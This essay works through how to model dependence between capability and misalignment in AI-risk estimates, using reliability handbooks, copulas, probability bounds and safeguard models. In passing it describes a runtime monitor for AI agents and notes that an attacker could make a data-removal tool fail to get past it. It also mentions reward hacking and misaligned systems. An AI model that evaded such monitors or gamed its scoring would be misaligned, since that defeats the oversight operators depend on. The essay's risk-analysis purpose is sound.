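Swain and Guttmann's handbook of human reliability, published by the American nuclear regulator in 1983, asks the analyst to choose among five grades of dependence. The choice rests on judgments such as whether the same person does both tasks and how close together they are in time. Each grade has a formula for the probability of a second error given the first. If m is the probability of the second error considered alone, all five formulas have the form

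P(second error given first) = w + (1 − w) × m.

The weight w, which is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1, is the chance that the first error makes the second certain. Otherwise, the second error keeps its usual probability. The table applies the formulas to c = 0.52 and m = 0.40, with C as the first error and M as the second. The last column shows what P(M given not C) would have to be for the marginal probability of M to remain 0.40.

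| Dependence | w | P(M given C) | P(C and M) | P(M given not C) required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.40 | 0.208 | 0.40 |
| Low | 1/20 | 0.43 | 0.224 | 0.37 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 0.49 | 0.253 | 0.31 |
| High | 1/2 | 0.70 | 0.364 | 0.075 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.52 | −0.25 |

The last row is impossible. If misalignment were certain whenever C occurred, M would have a probability of at least 0.52, but the forecaster put it at 0.40. With these marginals, P(M given C) can be at most 0.77. When c is 0.95, that limit falls to 0.42, so even the "low" grade of 0.43 is too high if M has a probability of 0.40.

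The handbook's own use of the formulas mostly avoids this problem because analysts often apply them to similar tasks with similar error rates. When c and m are equal, all five grades of dependence are possible. The handbook also has matching formulas for success following success, but using both sets changes the marginal probability of the second event to w × c + (1 − w) × m. Under complete dependence, that probability changes from 0.40 to 0.52. A forecaster who wants to keep both marginals needs a different method.

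One way to fix this is to start from the less likely event, M. "High" dependence then gives P(C given M) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.76, and the joint probability is 0.40 × 0.76 = 0.304. This method is consistent with both marginals at every grade of dependence. But 0.304 is well below the 0.364 in the table, so the meaning of "high dependence" depends on which event the analyst puts first.

The nuclear rules differ most for rare failures. The next table gives the probability of a second failure, given the first, when both failures have the same marginal probability.

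| Marginal probability | Independence | Geometric mean | Beta factor of 0.1 | "High" dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.505 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.10 | 0.5005 |

Under the geometric mean, the probability of a second failure given a first shrinks towards zero as failures get rarer, so the rule has no tail dependence. The beta factor and the "high" grade have tail dependence, with coefficients of 0.1 and 0.5. Analysts who chose a rule for its simplicity therefore also made an assumption, perhaps unknowingly, about how likely rare failures are to occur together.

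### One correlation for a pool of loans

Before 2008, banks bundled loans into pools and sold slices of each pool to investors. The junior slices absorbed the first losses, and the senior slices lost money only if a large share of the loans defaulted. Pricing a senior slice therefore required estimating the probability that many borrowers would default together. In 2000 the statistician David Li proposed calculating it with a copula, and the Gaussian version became the market's standard tool. The simplest version used the same latent correlation for every pair of loans in a pool.

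The table shows the effect of each assumption on a hypothetical pool of loans, so large that only the shared influence on the loans matters. The Clayton copula is oriented so that dependence is strongest among defaults, and it has the same rank correlation as the Gaussian copula in the row above it.

| Chance that each loan defaults | Dependence | More than 20% of loans default | More than half default |
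|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Gaussian, correlation 0.1 | 0.37% | 0.00001% |
| 5% | Gaussian, correlation 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.13% |
| 5% | Gaussian, correlation 0.5 | 6.9% | 1.0% |
| 5% | Clayton, θ = 1 | 8.1% | 3.6% |
| 10% | Gaussian, correlation 0.1 | 6.3% | 0.003% |

The Gaussian copula's lack of tail dependence is a fault because it can make the safest slices look safer than they are. Switching to the Clayton copula makes it 3.6 times as likely that more than half of the loans default. But the switch has little effect on a slice that begins to lose money at 20%. For that slice, raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.3 increases the risk of loss twelvefold, and doubling each loan's chance of default increases it seventeenfold.

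The model is also wrong to use a single correlation. Two mortgages in one city have more in common than two in different countries, and links between borrowers can strengthen in a recession. Traders could see that the single figure was wrong because the correlations they calculated from market prices differed between slices of the same pool. If one Gaussian copula with one correlation described the pool, every slice would have given the same correlation. Many traders kept the formula anyway and quoted a separate correlation for each slice, using the number to state a price even though it no longer described how borrowers behaved.

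Other errors came from how people used the model. They estimated mortgage default probabilities largely from years when house prices were rising, and no choice of copula can correct a marginal probability that is too low. Banks also built new pools out of slices of old ones, so small errors in the first calculation became large errors in the second. Specialists had published warnings in time, including Frey and McNeil's 2003 comparison of the Gaussian and t copulas.

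Replacing the Gaussian formula with a copula that has tail dependence would not have corrected errors in the marginals, so it might not have prevented the losses. If a model assumed a 5% default rate when the true rate was 10%, that error would remain under any copula. A forecaster who carefully models the link between C and M has the same problem if they take m from tests of weak systems.

### Carrying unknown dependence through a calculation

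Probability bounds analysis lets analysts calculate with uncertain quantities, such as dates, costs and doses, without assuming how they depend on each other. It extends the Fréchet bounds to these calculations. Kolmogorov had asked how much the distribution of a sum can vary when only the distributions of its two parts are known, and Makarov and Rüschendorf separately solved the problem in the early 1980s. Williamson and Downs published practical algorithms for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in 1990, and Ferson and others developed them into a method for risk assessment.

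The analyst represents each uncertain input as a probability box, or p-box, a pair of distribution functions that bound the true one. The analyst then combines the boxes step by step. Each result encloses every distribution that could arise from any dependence between the inputs, unless the analyst has evidence for a narrower assumption.

In an invented example, X is the number of years until somebody builds a dangerously capable system, and Y is the number of years until alignment methods are good enough for it. A forecaster thinks X is equally likely to fall anywhere between 10 and 30, and Y anywhere between 0 and 20. The outcome is dangerous if capability arrives first, meaning X is less than Y.

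| Dependence between the two dates | Probability that capability arrives first |
|---|---|
| Perfect positive | 0 |
| Independence | 0.125 |
| Perfect negative | 0.25 |
| Worst case | 0.50 |

The worst case is easy to derive. Capability takes at least ten years, so it can't arrive first unless alignment takes more than ten, and the probability of that is 0.50. More generally, for any date t,

P(X < Y) ≤ P(X < t) + P(Y > t),

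because if capability arrives after t and alignment before it, alignment is first. The tightest bound comes from the date that makes the right-hand side smallest.

A forecaster who tested only correlations of −1, 0 and 1 would report a range of 0 to 0.25 and miss half of the true range. In the worst case, capability arrives within 20 years in half of the futures and alignment follows just too late, while in the other half capability takes more than 20 years and alignment takes less than ten. No single correlation describes this combination. This problem doesn't arise for two yes/no events, because perfect positive and perfect negative dependence give the Fréchet bounds.

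A p-box can also represent uncertainty about the marginals. If the forecaster isn't sure whether the 20-year range for capability begins in year 8 or year 12, the earlier start raises the worst case to 0.60. The resulting interval, 0 to 0.60, reflects the forecaster's uncertainty but may be too wide to help with a decision.

Regulators have used the method. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, applied it to the risks that toxic industrial chemicals called PCBs pose to people and wildlife in the Housatonic River. Such studies have an advantage over forecasts of AI catastrophe because researchers can measure chemical concentrations in soil and fish. The width of the boxes partly reflects how much they have measured.

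### Networks and safeguards in AI risk models

Perrier's 2025 list of copulas for AI workflows leaves the modeller to choose the strength of the dependence. With a Bayesian network, another proposed tool for AI risk modelling, the modeller must state where the dependence comes from. The network is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table of conditional probabilities for each event. In the earlier example of racing and calm worlds, arrows would run from "race" to both C and M.

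That network needs five numbers: the probability of a race, and the probabilities of C and of M with and without one. Adding an arrow from C to M, to allow capability itself to affect a system's goals, raises the total to seven, the number needed to specify the probability of every combination of the three events. The smaller network needs two fewer because it assumes that C and M are independent once we know whether there is a race. A missing arrow therefore represents an assumption of independence, which readers can at least see and dispute.

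*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) applies the Fréchet bounds to safeguards around a deployed AI system. If one control fails 10% of the time and another 20%, the chance that both fail is 2% if the failures are independent, but the bounds allow anything from 0 to 10%. The method uses the bounds unless someone demonstrates independence, for example by testing the system with both controls degraded. For severe harms, it also requires at least one stress scenario, which can include the failure of a component that several controls share. Analysts don't need to assign the scenario a probability, because it tests whether the organisation could withstand the failure.

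Demonstrating independence would be hard. Srivastava's formula requires 149 trials without a joint failure to show, at 95% confidence, that the joint failure rate is below 2%. A pair of controls that were independent would pass that test only about one time in twenty, so most users of the method would have to work with the 10% figure. Srivastava states that nobody has yet validated the method empirically, and illustrates it with an invented customer-refund agent.

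Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and several other institutions, have gone further towards a working tool. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, they built a monitor that calculates, before an AI agent takes an action, the highest probability that the action would break a security rule. In their main example, an agent removes sensitive data from one file, merges the result with a second file and sends it to an outside company. The chance of containing sensitive data is 90% for the first file and 20% for the second, and the removal tool fails 10% of the time.

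Under independence, the chance of a leak is 0.09 + 0.20 − 0.018 = 27.2%. In the worst case, the tool fails only when the first file is sensitive and the second is not, so the chance of a tool failure (10%) and the chance of sensitive data in the second file (20%) add up to 30%. If the company blocks any action with a leak probability of 30% or more, a monitor that assumes independence allows this one.

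The gap of 2.8 percentage points is small, but it grows with the number of safeguards. Solko-Breslin and colleagues point out that running the same removal tool twice on a file may achieve nothing, because the tool will miss the same data again. In their example, a second run would lower the estimate that assumes independence from 27.2% to 20.7% and leave the worst case at 30%. A developer who assumed independence could therefore keep lowering the estimated risk by adding useless checks.

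Finding the exact worst case means considering every combination of true and false facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each new fact. The monitor instead tracks only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts, which is fast enough to do while the agent works. Solko-Breslin and colleagues prove that the result is never below the true worst case, but it can be above it and block harmless actions. Users who know that two failures are independent, or know the direction of their dependence, can enter that information to get a tighter result.

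The team tested the monitor on standard benchmarks, including tasks for agents that use a computer's command line, and reports a better balance between security and usefulness than earlier methods. These tests used working software, unlike Srivastava's invented example, but they didn't measure how well the monitor protects a company's files in actual use. The guarantee also depends on correct marginal probabilities, so it assumes that attackers can't make the tools fail more often. An attacker who learned which kinds of data the removal tool misses could make it fail more often without changing any correlation.

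## Which dependence assumptions can be defended?

A forecaster has five main options for the dependence between C and M: treat them as independent, assume only that the dependence is positive, assume only that it is negative, name a common cause and limit its effect, or assume nothing. The table shows what each option implies for the two pairs of marginals. For Carlsmith's pair, the probability of catastrophe is again 0.247 × P(C and M). In the common-cause row, the cause changes c by at most 0.36 and m by at most 0.40 for the first pair, and each by at most 0.16 for the second.

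| Assumption | P(C and M) at (0.52, 0.40) | P(catastrophe) | P(C and M) at (0.10, 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.208 | 5.1% | 0.01 |
| Positive, unknown size | 0.208 to 0.40 | 5.1% to 9.9% | 0.01 to 0.10 |
| Negative, unknown size | 0 to 0.208 | 0% to 5.1% | 0 to 0.01 |
| Limited common cause | 0.172 to 0.244 | 4.2% to 6.0% | 0.004 to 0.016 |
| None | 0 to 0.40 | 0% to 9.9% | 0 to 0.10 |

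### Independence and maximum entropy

Carlsmith sees little direct connection between how easy alignment is and when capable AI arrives. If he is right and nothing else links the events, independence is correct. The best argument for independence when a forecaster knows nothing about the link is the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy measures the information missing from a probability distribution. For the 2×2 table it is

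H = −(the sum of p × ln p over the four cells).

According to *How Artificial Intelligence Leads to Knowledge Why* (2025), a rational agent who knows only the separate probabilities of some events should choose the joint distribution with the highest entropy, since any other would claim knowledge the agent doesn't have. Write x for P(C and M). Raising x slightly adds the same amount to "C and M" and "neither" and takes it from the other two cells, so H changes at the rate

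ln[(c − x)(m − x) / (x(1 − c − m + x))].

H peaks where this rate is zero, so the fraction must equal 1. Multiplying out gives x = c × m, the condition for independence. *Observational nonidentifiability, generalized likelihood and free energy* (2020) describes a simple joint distribution of this kind as a null hypothesis and a starting point for better approximations, and this modest use is reasonable.

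The maximum-entropy argument is weaker as a reason to believe that the joint probability equals the product of the marginals. Entropy is highest at the product, but the peak is rather flat. With both marginals at 0.10, tripling the joint probability from 0.01 to about 0.03 lowers the entropy by only 3%. Other rules for filling in missing information also give very different answers from the same marginals.

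| Rule | (0.52, 0.40) | (0.10, 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest Shannon entropy (H above) | 0.208 | 0.01 |
| Highest Tsallis entropy | 0.21 | 0 |
| Centre of mass | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Lowest Shannon entropy | 0 | 0.10 |

The Tsallis entropy used here is 1 minus the sum of the squared cell probabilities. *Majorisation as a theory for uncertainty* (2020) shows that it can peak at a dependent distribution. The centre-of-mass rule takes an equally weighted average of all joint distributions with the right marginals, which for two events gives the midpoint of the Fréchet bounds. *Measure Selection* (2013) argues that this rule is at least as intuitively appealing as maximum entropy. The last rule, which also appears in *Observational nonidentifiability*, is to find the strongest association that the marginals allow. All four rules use only c and m, so a forecaster needs a reason to prefer the first.

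*Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2025) presents maximum entropy as a way to avoid assumptions that have no evidence behind them. But one of its axioms, strong system independence, requires the joint distribution to equal the product of the separate distributions. Anyone who uses that axiom to justify treating C and M as independent has already assumed that they are.

Maximum entropy also depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose a die shows 1 or 2 with probability 1/3, and 2 or 3 with probability 1/3. Over the six faces, the distribution with the highest entropy is the fair die, so both events occur (the die shows 2) with probability 1/6. If we use a 2×2 table of the two events instead, the same principle gives 1/9. We have no list of possible AI futures that is as natural as the six faces of a die.

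The principle supports assuming independence only when a forecaster knows nothing beyond the marginals. *A Polynomial-time Fragment of Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation (Technical Report)* (2018) states this condition and warns that independence can otherwise give improper probabilities. A forecaster who knows how a race between developers would affect each event knows more than the marginals. In the earlier example of racing and calm worlds, maximum entropy makes C and M independent within each world, and the joint probability is 0.0164 instead of 0.01.

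Ferson and colleagues argue that a lack of evidence about dependence never justifies assuming independence. They also point out that even if C and M were each independent of a third condition, they could still be perfectly dependent on each other.

Defending independence requires evidence that P(M given C) and P(M given not C) are nearly equal. If P(C) is 0.52 and P(M) is 0.40, the product P(C) × P(M) is within 10% of the true joint probability only when P(M given C) is between 0.36 and 0.44, which means a relative risk between 0.81 and 1.23. If both probabilities are 0.10, the relative risk must be between 0.89 and 1.11. Nobody has measured the relative risk nearly that precisely.

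### Positive dependence of unknown size

Misalignment is plausibly more likely in the futures where someone uses a dangerous system, because the two could share a cause. Possible common causes include competitive racing, a training method that produces both capability and bad goals, and pressure to grant AI systems wider permissions. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic incentives to push more capable systems into higher-stakes uses. Uuk and colleagues report an upward trend in several of the properties they link to loss of control, and add that the dynamics that theoretical arguments describe may appear only at levels of capability nobody has tested. In a small experimental example, both capability and motive scores rose when Huang and colleagues turned on reasoning in three Qwen models.

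A list of mechanisms is not enough to determine the direction of the dependence, though. Suppose there are eight equally likely futures, four with a race and four without. C happens in two of the futures with a race and one without. M is true in the other two with a race and a different one without. A race doubles the probability of each event, from 1/4 to 1/2, yet C and M never happen together. This could occur if developers in a race either solved alignment and deployed their systems, or failed to solve it and noticed in time to avoid deployment. To infer positive dependence from a common cause, a forecaster also has to consider how C and M are related once the cause is known.

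Reviewers have few ways to catch this kind of mistake. Ferson and colleagues note that analysts can specify almost any pattern of positive and negative dependences among several variables without contradicting themselves, whereas a table of correlations must pass a mathematical consistency test. A claim that two variables are positively dependent therefore needs its own argument.

The assumption also does not change the top of the range. Someone can use it to show that the risk is at least 5.1%, but they need to know how strong the dependence is to tell whether the risk is closer to 5% or 10%.

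### Negative dependence of unknown size

Competence is a common cause that could make the dependence negative. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, the AI safety researcher explained why he was more optimistic than some of his colleagues. A reader replied with two examples of how the events in such an argument might be linked.

For example, a society too incompetent to align artificial general intelligence may also be too incompetent to build it. If so, competence makes C more likely and M less likely, so C and M are negatively dependent, and multiplying their marginal probabilities overstates the risk.

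In the other example, competence means the ability to hold back rather than the ability to build. A society that can't align a dangerous system may also be bad at coordinating not to build one. Low competence then makes both C and M more likely, which is positive dependence. Because "competence" can mean either skill, a forecaster who says it affects both events also has to say whether it mostly helps people build dangerous systems or mostly helps them refrain.

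Testing is the other main reason to expect negative dependence, since developers may hold back systems that misbehave. But C happens if anyone uses a dangerous system. If ten developers each have a misaligned system, and each independently has a 90% chance of holding it back, there is still a 65% chance that at least one uses it. Tests also have to keep up with development, and Sienicki and Sienicki describe a "control lag" in which developers scale up a system or connect it to new tools before the matching evaluations are ready. They add that the lag need not lead to failure, because existing restrictions may be enough and developers can postpone deployment.

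If a forecaster wrongly assumes negative dependence and both events are unlikely, the estimate can be far too low, because the true joint probability can be many times the product of the separate probabilities. To defend the assumption, the forecaster would need records of how often developers found serious misalignment before use and what they then did. The records would have to cover unreleased systems and the least careful developers, because one exception is enough for C to occur.

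### A common cause with a limited effect

The competence example becomes easier to judge with numbers. Let Z be a condition that affects both events, and write c(Z) and m(Z) for the probabilities of C and M once Z is known. If nothing else links the events, they are independent given Z, so

P(C and M given Z) = c(Z) × m(Z).

The overall joint probability is the average of this product over the possible values of Z. The averages of c(Z) and m(Z) are c and m, so the covariance formula for forecasters' answers applies here too, with conditions of the world in place of forecasters:

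P(C and M) = c × m + Cov(c(Z), m(Z)).

When Z has only two values, with probabilities q and 1 − q, the covariance is q(1 − q) times the difference in c times the difference in m.

Suppose there are two equally likely conditions. c is 0.70 in one and 0.34 in the other, and m is 0.60 in one and 0.20 in the other. The averages are 0.52 and 0.40, as in Carlsmith's pair.

| | First condition | Second condition | P(C and M) | P(catastrophe) |
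|---|---|---|---|---|
| High values coincide | 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.420 | 0.34 × 0.20 = 0.068 | 0.244 | 6.0% |
| High values do not coincide | 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.140 | 0.34 × 0.60 = 0.204 | 0.172 | 4.2% |

The first row could describe a race to build AI, and the second a society whose competence helps it both build AI and align it. The covariance is 0.036 in the first row and −0.036 in the second. So a cause that doubles the probability of C and changes the probability of M by a factor of three moves the 5.1% estimate by only about one percentage point, up in the first row and down in the second.

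However many values Z has, the covariance can't exceed, in either direction, a quarter of the range of c(Z) times the range of m(Z). A forecaster who is confident that c stays between 0.34 and 0.70 and m between 0.20 and 0.60 under every condition can use 0.172 to 0.244 for the joint probability without deciding how likely each condition is. To reach the upper Fréchet bound of 0.40 with two equally likely conditions, c would have to be 1.00 and m 0.80 under one condition, and c 0.04 and m 0 under the other, and few proposed causes have effects nearly that large.

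Unlikely events need more care because a rare condition can account for most of their joint probability. Suppose both marginals are 0.10 and C and M are independent within each condition. With two equally likely conditions, the joint probability can't exceed 0.02. Now suppose instead that one future in twenty contains an all-out race in which C and M each have a 90% chance. Each must then have a probability of about 0.058 in the other futures to keep the marginals at 0.10. The joint probability is about 0.044, more than four times the product of the marginals. A forecaster who makes this assumption has to defend the probability of the race as well as its effects.

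The model's weakest assumption is that C and M are independent once Z is known. If we drop it and apply the Fréchet bounds within each condition, the joint probability lies between 0.15 and 0.40 when the high values coincide, and between 0 and 0.27 when they don't. Naming a common cause therefore rules out part of the range, but most of the narrowing to a single figure came from assuming that C and M have no other link.

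Adding more causes to a model doesn't always help. Ferson and colleagues warn that a model of every source of dependence soon becomes unwieldy. They give the example of a dam engineer who would have to break rainfall down into independent variables, which even meteorologists can't do.

Two causes can also have opposite effects on the dependence between C and M, so that they cancel out. Suppose a race raises c by 0.18 and m by 0.20, and its absence lowers them by the same amounts. Competence, which is independent of the race, raises c by 0.18 and lowers m by 0.20, and incompetence does the opposite. If all four combinations are equally likely, the joint probability is exactly 0.208, as if C and M were independent. Now suppose a treaty ends the race. The marginals fall to 0.34 and 0.20, whose product is 0.068. The joint probability is only 0.032, because competence is now the only shared cause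 and it makes C and M negatively dependent. A forecaster who had concluded that the events were unrelated would overestimate the remaining risk by about a factor of two.

Even so, this is the easiest of the four substantive assumptions to argue about. Historians and policy researchers can study how much racing changes developers' behaviour, and critics can dispute the 0.60 or the 0.20 separately. Defending the assumption requires an estimate of each event's probability under each condition, and a reason to think that little dependence between the events remains within each condition.

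### Making no assumption

The Fréchet bounds require no evidence about dependence, so they are the hardest to dispute. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) extends the idea to larger models. It keeps the marginal distributions fixed and searches all the joint distributions that fit them, including independence. For C and M, this means varying the joint probability between the Fréchet bounds.

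Ferson and colleagues recommend that analysts start with no assumption about dependence and narrow the range of estimates only as evidence or theory allows. If the range is still too wide to support a decision, they think people should collect more evidence. The usual practice is to start from independence and look for reasons to add a correlation.

That advice is sound for writing up an estimate, but it can't always settle a decision. The bounds are enough for someone who would act the same way at 0% and at 9.9%. If the choice depends on whether the risk is above 3%, the decision-maker also has to judge which part of the range is more credible, and the bounds don't show that.

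A forecaster can leave the dependence between C and M open and still make assumptions about the other premises. If Carlsmith's later premises are kept as conditional probabilities, the probability of catastrophe ranges from 0% to 9.9%, compared with 0% to 40% if nothing is assumed about the dependence among all six premises. These bounds assume that c and m are marginal probabilities. If the 40% was already conditional on C, the joint probability is 0.208, and a range of 0 to 0.40 overstates the forecaster's uncertainty.

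### How definitions change the sign

Two people who agree about every possible future can still disagree about whether the dependence is positive if they define C differently. Carlsmith's definition covers only systems that make plans and understand what power would let them do. A broader definition might include any system able to cause a catastrophe, such as a tool that designs viruses but pursues no goals of its own. M is the claim that "such a system" would have misaligned goals, so changing C also changes which systems M is about.

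| Future | Share of futures | M, if C includes tools | M, if C requires planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone uses a dangerous planning system | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Someone uses only a dangerous tool | 30% | 10% | 40% |
| Nobody uses either | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Under the broad definition, C covers the first two rows. P(M given C) is 35% and P(M given not C) is 40%, so the dependence is slightly negative. Under the narrow definition, C covers only the first row. The second row belongs to "not C", and M there refers to what a planning system would have been like if someone had built one. P(M given C) is 60% and P(M given not C) is 40%, so the dependence is positive. The joint probability hardly changes, falling from 0.21 to 0.18. A forecaster who took the sign of the dependence from someone using the other definition could still get the joint probability badly wrong.

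Defining C to require that someone *uses* the system can also reverse the sign of the dependence. In the earlier example with 50 strong and 50 weak models, misalignment was more common among strong models than weak ones when we counted every model developers built, but slightly less common when we counted only those they released.

Overlapping definitions create dependence. Sienicki and Sienicki, citing earlier work by Shevlane and others, distinguish a system's ability to do something harmful from its tendency to do it. Many lists of system properties mix the two. Uuk and colleagues call their eight properties "capability-focused", but the list includes both situational awareness, which is largely an ability, and reward hacking, the tendency to exploit flaws in how people score a system's work. If a forecaster counted reward hacking towards both C and M, the two would tend to occur together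 because the same observation was evidence for each. That association would not show whether capability affects goals.

### What present systems can tell us

Tests of current models provide at best evidence about P(M given not C), but the estimate needs P(M given C).

Suppose the tests somehow established that P(M given not C) is 0.20. With c = 0.52, P(M given C) could still be anything from 0 to 1, so m could be anything from 0.10 to 0.62. If the forecaster also had an independent reason to believe m was 0.40, P(M given C) would have to be 0.58. But the only obvious way to estimate m is to average the two conditional probabilities, which requires already knowing P(M given C).

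Better tests may not close this gap in time. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies and found that none had high external validity, meaning strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour outside the laboratory. They suggest it may be impossible to get such evidence responsibly for the most dangerous properties, since a realistic test could itself be dangerous. They also judged situational awareness in the models studied "weakly implausible", though more generous scoring could shift this to "weakly plausible". If C requires situational awareness, most of the evidence comes from systems that don't meet the definition.

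To use results from present systems, a forecaster has to assume something about how misalignment changes with capability. One option is to assume a range for the relative risk. If tests of present systems put P(M given not C) at 0.20, and the forecaster assumes that misalignment is between half and twice as likely with dangerous capability, then P(M given C) is between 0.10 and 0.40. The forecaster has to defend the assumed range separately, because the tests only estimate P(M given not C).

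### Asking for the conditional probability

The simplest way to avoid a dependence assumption is to ask experts for P(M given C) and multiply it by c. By the chain rule, the product is the joint probability, so no copula, correlation or relative risk is needed. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence between event probabilities. They call for structured questioning of experts, with calibration.

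The alternative is to collect c and m and correct their product afterwards. This needs a third figure for the strength of the dependence, and errors in that figure can change the result substantially. At (0.10, 0.10), changing the relative risk from 2 to 3 raises the joint probability from 0.018 to 0.025, an increase of more than a third. The correction also gives the wrong result if the experts had already assumed C when they estimated M.

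Correction is still useful when the original experts are unavailable, or when c and m come from separate studies. The result should then be a range, because whoever makes the correction is guessing how the experts would have answered.

Experts who are asked the direct question can still make the failure of imagination that Carlsmith warns about, and they may also misread the question. In the example of racing and calm worlds, *learning* that C has happened raises the probability of a race from 50% to 90%, so P(M given C) is 0.164. If an expert instead imagines that one laboratory builds a dangerous system regardless of the state of the world, C is no longer evidence of a race, and the answer stays at 0.10. The chain rule requires the first answer. A good question would ask the expert to suppose that C has happened, describe how it most likely came about, and then estimate the probability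 of M.

Asking for more than one figure exposes some of these mistakes. Suppose an expert gives c = 0.52, P(M given C) = 0.60, P(M given not C) = 0.30 and m = 0.40. The first three imply that m is 0.456, so at least one answer has to change. If the expert keeps P(M given C) = 0.60, the joint probability of C and M is 0.312. If the expert keeps m and P(M given not C) instead, it is 0.256. This difference is worth discussing with the expert before anyone calculates a probability of catastrophe, and it can't be detected from c and m alone.

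The expert can also check P(M given C) by working out the reverse, P(C given M). If the expert settles on m = 0.456 and a joint probability of 0.312, P(C given M) should be about 0.68. An expert who thinks developers would usually hold back a misaligned system may find 0.68 much too high, and would then have to lower P(M given C) as well.

### What an estimate has to state

Some recent risk models make their assumptions fairly easy to check. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies the probabilities of the phases of an attack and states that each probability is conditional on the success of all earlier phases. It also states that the model assumes independence between different pathways of attack. A reader who thinks one new AI capability would make several pathways easier at once therefore knows which assumption to dispute.

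*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) also multiplies the probabilities of steps. Its network gives only the overall probability of a successful attack, and the paper acknowledges that the network can't answer every question about how the steps are related, such as the probability that one tactic succeeds given that another has. When a tactic needs several techniques, the model multiplies their expected probabilities of success. This is correct if the techniques are independent, or if each probability is conditional on the success of the necessary techniques before it. If uncertainty about the attacker's skill affects all of the probabilities, multiplying their separate averages leaves out the covariance.

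For C and M, readers can check the dependence assumption only if the estimate states:

- what C and M mean, over what period, for which systems, and whether C requires use
- whether the figure for M is marginal or conditional, and on exactly what
- P(M given not C), or another measure of how strong the link is
- for a common cause, how likely each condition is, how c and m change with it, and why no other link matters much
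- which evidence comes from existing systems, and what the forecaster assumed in order to extend it to dangerous ones
- what result would change the assumption

Carlsmith's estimate meets the first two requirements well but the third only in part, because he gives no probability that alignment is hard in futures where nobody can build the systems he describes. If he put P(M given not C) at 0.30, for example, readers could work out that m is about 0.35 and that he considers misalignment a third more likely with dangerous capability than without it. The joint probability would still be 0.208, but someone who expected a much stronger link could ask why he thought it was so weak.
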